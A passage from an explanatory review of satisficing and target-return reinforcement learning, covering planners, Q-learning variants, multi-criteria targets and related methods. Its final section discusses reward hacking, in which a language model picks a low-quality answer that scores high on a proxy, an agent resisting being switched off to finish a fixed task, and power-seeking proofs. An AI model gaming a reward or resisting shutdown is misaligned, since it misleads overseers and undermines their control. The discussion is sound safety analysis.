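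The expected return therefore equals the request if the request is within the starting state's range and the agent's model of the environment is correct. Dima and colleagues also assume that the agent can see the full state, that there are finitely many states, and that the agent never returns to a state it has left. Adding a step counter to the state satisfies the last condition. Unlike a Decision Transformer, the planner doesn't need recordings of episodes that earned the requested return.

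The guarantee doesn't limit how much the score varies between episodes. An agent could also average 5 by aiming for 6 in five episodes out of six and for 0 in the other, which would be useless to someone who wanted a steady opponent.

### Subtracting or rescaling

Step 4 is the same as the Decision Transformer's subtraction unless chance affects the rewards. In the example, the target fell from 5 to 2 after the agent earned 3.

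In the earlier variant of the game, a coin gives the player 0 or 3 points at step one, and the player chooses only the second move. The expected total can range from 1.5 to 4.5. If the operator asks for 2, subtracting the points already received leaves a target of 2 after an unlucky toss and −1 after a lucky one. The agent can't earn −1, so it takes 0 and finishes with 3, which raises its average to 2.5. The rescaling rule sets a target of 0.5 after either toss, so the average is 2, as requested.

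Rescaling is worse if the operator wants the same score every time. Suppose the request is for 3. With subtraction, the agent always finishes with exactly 3, as a Decision Transformer would. With rescaling, it aims for 1.5 more points either way. If it mixes the two nearest moves, 1 and 3, only an eighth of its episodes return 3:

| Return | Subtraction | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 37.5% |
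| 3 | 100% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 37.5% |
| 6 | 0% | 12.5% |

Both columns average 3. The rescaling rule guarantees only the average, so it doesn't use later moves to make up for earlier luck. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that keep the variance of the total low, which would restore some of that correction.

### Learning the ranges

A planner needs a complete model of its environment, which few real tasks provide. During an internship under Heitzig, Dumas (2023, *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*) tried to learn the necessary values from experience instead. The agents trained by acting in their environments, so the experiments were not offline.

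Dumas's first method replaces the maximum in Q-learning with a point between the lowest and highest values:

$$y = r + \gamma\left[\min_{a'} Q(s',a') + \lambda\left(\max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the number that the estimate moves towards, and the developer fixes $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary Q-learning, and with $\lambda = 0$ the agent tries to score as little as possible. The agent then mixes two actions so that their average value is a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the lowest action value to the highest.

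In the two-step game, $\lambda = 0.5$ gives half the maximum score. This holds when actions affect only the immediate reward, but it can fail when they also affect which state comes next. In one of Dumas's examples, the expected return is $20\lambda^2$, so $\lambda = 0.5$ gives 5 out of a possible 20. An operator has to know how the expected return varies with $\lambda$ in a given task to choose the setting for a desired score.

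The experiments used deep Q-networks (neural networks trained by Q-learning) and showed the same thing. In a repeated bandit, where the agent keeps choosing among levers with noisy payouts, the return rose linearly with $\lambda$. In a boat race on a small grid, the curve looked quadratic. In an empty room with a reward only for reaching the far corner, the curve was noisy and dropped at $\lambda = 1$, where the method is an ordinary deep Q-network. That network was unstable on this task, so targets did not cause all of the problems.

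Dumas's next method takes a target return directly and uses the rescaling rule. It learns three value functions, one for the agent's own behaviour and one for each end of the range. Dumas trained a separate agent for each of ten targets, so even if the method had worked, an operator could not have changed the target after training.

Subtraction was more stable than rescaling, although in theory rescaling should have done better, and blends of the two rules did best when they were mostly subtraction. Dumas attributes this to rescaling's need for accurate values, whereas Q-learning only needs to rank the actions correctly. Early in training, the estimates are too low. Suppose that in the two-step game a network has wrongly learned that taking 3 leads to a total between 3 and 4, when the true range is 3 to 6. The agent then treats a request for 4 as a request for the maximum. After taking 3,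 it aims for the top of the next range, takes 3 again and scores 6. With subtraction, the remaining target would have been 1 and the total would have been 4.

The agent's behaviour also affects what it learns. It tries fewer random actions as training goes on, and Dumas found that it could settle into a policy while its values were still inaccurate, and miss the target. The three value functions depend on each other and on the policy, which makes this problem worse.

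A last method separates these parts by training one agent with a low $\lambda$ and another with a high one, and using their values as the ends of the range. The operator can then request any return in between without retraining. After 100,000 steps on the bandit and the boat race, both agents had settled on their final policies, but their value estimates were still too low, and rescaling did worse than subtraction. After a million steps, rescaling had caught up, which supports the explanation that inaccurate values had caused its worse results.

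The method still did poorly in the empty room. Dumas suspected that the low-scoring agent mostly learned about the corner where it stayed, while the high-scoring agent learned about the route to the goal. An agent asked for an intermediate score may need values for places that neither of them visited often. Dumas proposed more training under the combined policy but had not tried it. He concluded that the methods were promising in bandits but not stable enough to replace ordinary Q-learning.

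Dima and colleagues are a little more hopeful, reporting that preliminary experiments with a single score suggest reinforcement learning can supply the values their planner needs. Nobody appears to have published a sweep of such an agent on the D4RL robots, so its target error can't yet be compared with a Decision Transformer's.

### Several targets at once

The 2024 planner also accepts targets for several totals at once. The operator specifies a region instead of a single number, and the agent keeps its expected totals inside that region. In Dima and colleagues' example, a shopper wants ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

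The harmful version of the two-step game, in which each 3 does one unit of harm, shows how this works. If we plot average points against average harm, everything the agent can achieve lies in a triangle:

| Corner | Average points | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Always take 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always take 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Always take 3 | 6 | 2 |

A request for 4 points with at most half a unit of harm lies outside the triangle, so the planner can tell before the first move that it is impossible. The agent can meet a request for 3 points with the same harm limit by playing 1 + 1 half the time and 1 + 3 the other half. It could also score 3 by playing 0 + 3 every time, but that does twice as much harm, and a request for points alone would not rule it out.

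In larger problems, the achievable region can have many corners, so Dima and colleagues work inside a simpler shape whose corners are the results of a few reference policies, one more than the number of criteria. At each step, the agent picks one candidate action freely and, for each corner, one action that moves the expected totals towards it. It then chooses among these candidates at random, with probabilities that keep the expected totals in the requested region and favour the freely picked action as much as possible.

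The preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, but listing every transition is impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles. Finding the reference policies seems to take a number of attempts proportional to the number of criteria, though this is a conjecture based on random test environments.

The criteria can also be events, so an operator could ask for at least a 90% chance of recovery and at most a 1% chance of an adverse event. The planner would still need a correct model of the patient.

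### Targets that are only minimums

Several other value-based methods use a target, but most treat it as a level to reach or exceed. This is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting any option that is good enough. Dumas points out that a maximiser is also a satisficer by this definition.

Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, use the target to decide how much a deep Q-network should explore. For each state they set a level

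$$\aleph(s) = \beta\, \aleph_G + (1 - \beta) \max_a Q(s,a)$$

where $\aleph_G$ is the target for the whole episode and $\beta$ is the agent's current shortfall as a fraction of that target. An agent that is far from its target explores widely. Once its average return reaches the target, $\beta$ is zero, the level equals the highest action value, and the agent favours the best action it knows.

They set the target to 195 out of 200 in CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and to 1 in a navigation task where 1 was the only reward. In CartPole, their agent learned faster than ordinary deep Q-networks with or without a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, and it kept its advantage when the navigation reward was hard to find. But both targets require good performance. A target of 50 in CartPole would probably make the agent stop exploring sooner, but nothing in the rule would make it drop the pole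 after 50 steps.

A follow-up from the same laboratory looks at targets that are too high. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study bandits in which the agent scores each lever as

$$I_i = \rho_i\,(\bar{r}_i - S)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the lever's share of past pulls, $\bar{r}_i$ its average payout and $S$ the target level. If some lever beats the target, the agent sticks with it. If none does, every score is negative, and rarely pulled levers look better because their shortfall counts for less. With two levers that pay 0.4 and 0.6 on average and a target of 0.8, the agent would go on pulling the worse lever about a third of the time forever. In simulations, adjusting the level in light of the payouts reduced the loss.

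*Sat-EnQ* (2025) caps value estimates during Q-learning to make training more stable. The cap rises as the agent improves, so an operator can't use it to hold the agent at a middling score.

*R2L* (2025) comes closer to a return-conditioned value function. Its Q-function takes the return still needed, $\rho$, as an input and estimates the probability of getting at least that much:

$$q(s,a,\rho) = \Pr\left[\text{remaining return} \ge \rho \mid s, a\right]$$

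The agent picks the action with the highest probability of meeting the target. In the gambling task, it would always take the safe action when asked for 1, unlike a Decision Transformer. But in the two-step game, it would be indifferent between scores of 4 and 6 when asked for at least 4. The method therefore suits an operator who needs a reliable minimum, but not one who wants a weaker opponent.

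### The case for not maximising

SatisfIA builds these agents for safety. A reward function is usually an imperfect proxy for what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a proxy can track real quality early in training, until strong optimisation pushes the model towards unusual outputs that the evaluator has rarely seen. The project expects an agent with a modest target to have less reason to produce such outputs.

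A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes it possible to check this. A language model can give three answers:

| Answer | Usual frequency | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A maximiser always gives the third answer, which has the lowest quality. Suppose an operator instead asks for an average proxy reward of 0.55, close to the model's usual average. The agent can meet this request by alternating between the first two answers, for an average quality of 0.75. But it can also meet it by giving the second answer 56% of the time and the third 44%, for an average quality of only 0.51.

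So an agent with a modest target is no longer pushed towards the third answer, but it can still choose it. Both mixtures do better than the maximiser here only because the maximiser picks the worst answer. If there were a fourth answer with a low proxy reward and terrible quality, an agent could use it to lower its average proxy reward.

A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected return and picks at random from the top few per cent. It would handle this example better, giving the first answer 96% of the time if it drew from the top 51%. This relies on the behaviour in the base distribution being mostly harmless. Dima and colleagues' planner has no base distribution unless the designer adds one.

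They therefore use the freedom that a modest target leaves the agent to choose among policies. Usually only a few policies achieve the maximum, but many achieve a middling average. One proposed criterion for choosing is how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from watching people. Another is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried. In a game without luck, this is the logarithm of the number of ways the agent could still play. Avoiding states with high disordering potential should keep an agent away from positions where a malfunction could do a lot of damage, and perhaps from positions of great power.

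If an agent minimised such a criterion strictly, any flaw in it would cause the same trouble as a flawed reward. Dima and colleagues suggest combining the criteria into soft preferences:

$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\Big(-\beta \sum_j \alpha_j\, g_j(a)\Big)$$

Here $g_j(a)$ is action $a$'s score on criterion $j$, $\alpha_j$ is that criterion's weight, and a small $\beta$ keeps the choice fairly random. They consider some randomness a safeguard in itself, because a randomly chosen action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

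One objection is that a limited goal can still justify extreme means. An agent that must deliver a fixed quantity of something has a reason to stop people from switching it off before it finishes. Heitzig answers that avoiding maximisation may be necessary for safety but is not a complete plan, and that a system should refuse tasks that conflict with what other people want.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises a more formal objection, with a proof that covers satisficing agents as well as optimal ones. Its small example has three outcomes, two in one group and one on its own. It assigns them utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in each of the six possible orders, and the agent picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3. Averaged over the six orders, the agent picks from the larger group two thirds of the time. If gaining power keeps more outcomes within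 reach than giving it up, agents with a wide range of goals will tend to gain power, whether or not they maximise.

Heitzig replies that this counting argument applies to agents that choose at random among acceptable options, whereas SatisfIA's agents should choose by explicit safety criteria. In the example, two thirds is what an agent would get by picking an outcome at random. But the reply depends on having criteria that recognise dangerous plans, and the more random the agent's choice, the more the counting argument applies to it. Dima and colleagues prove that their agents can meet a request while leaving room for such criteria, but they have not tested whether the criteria they propose make an agent safer.
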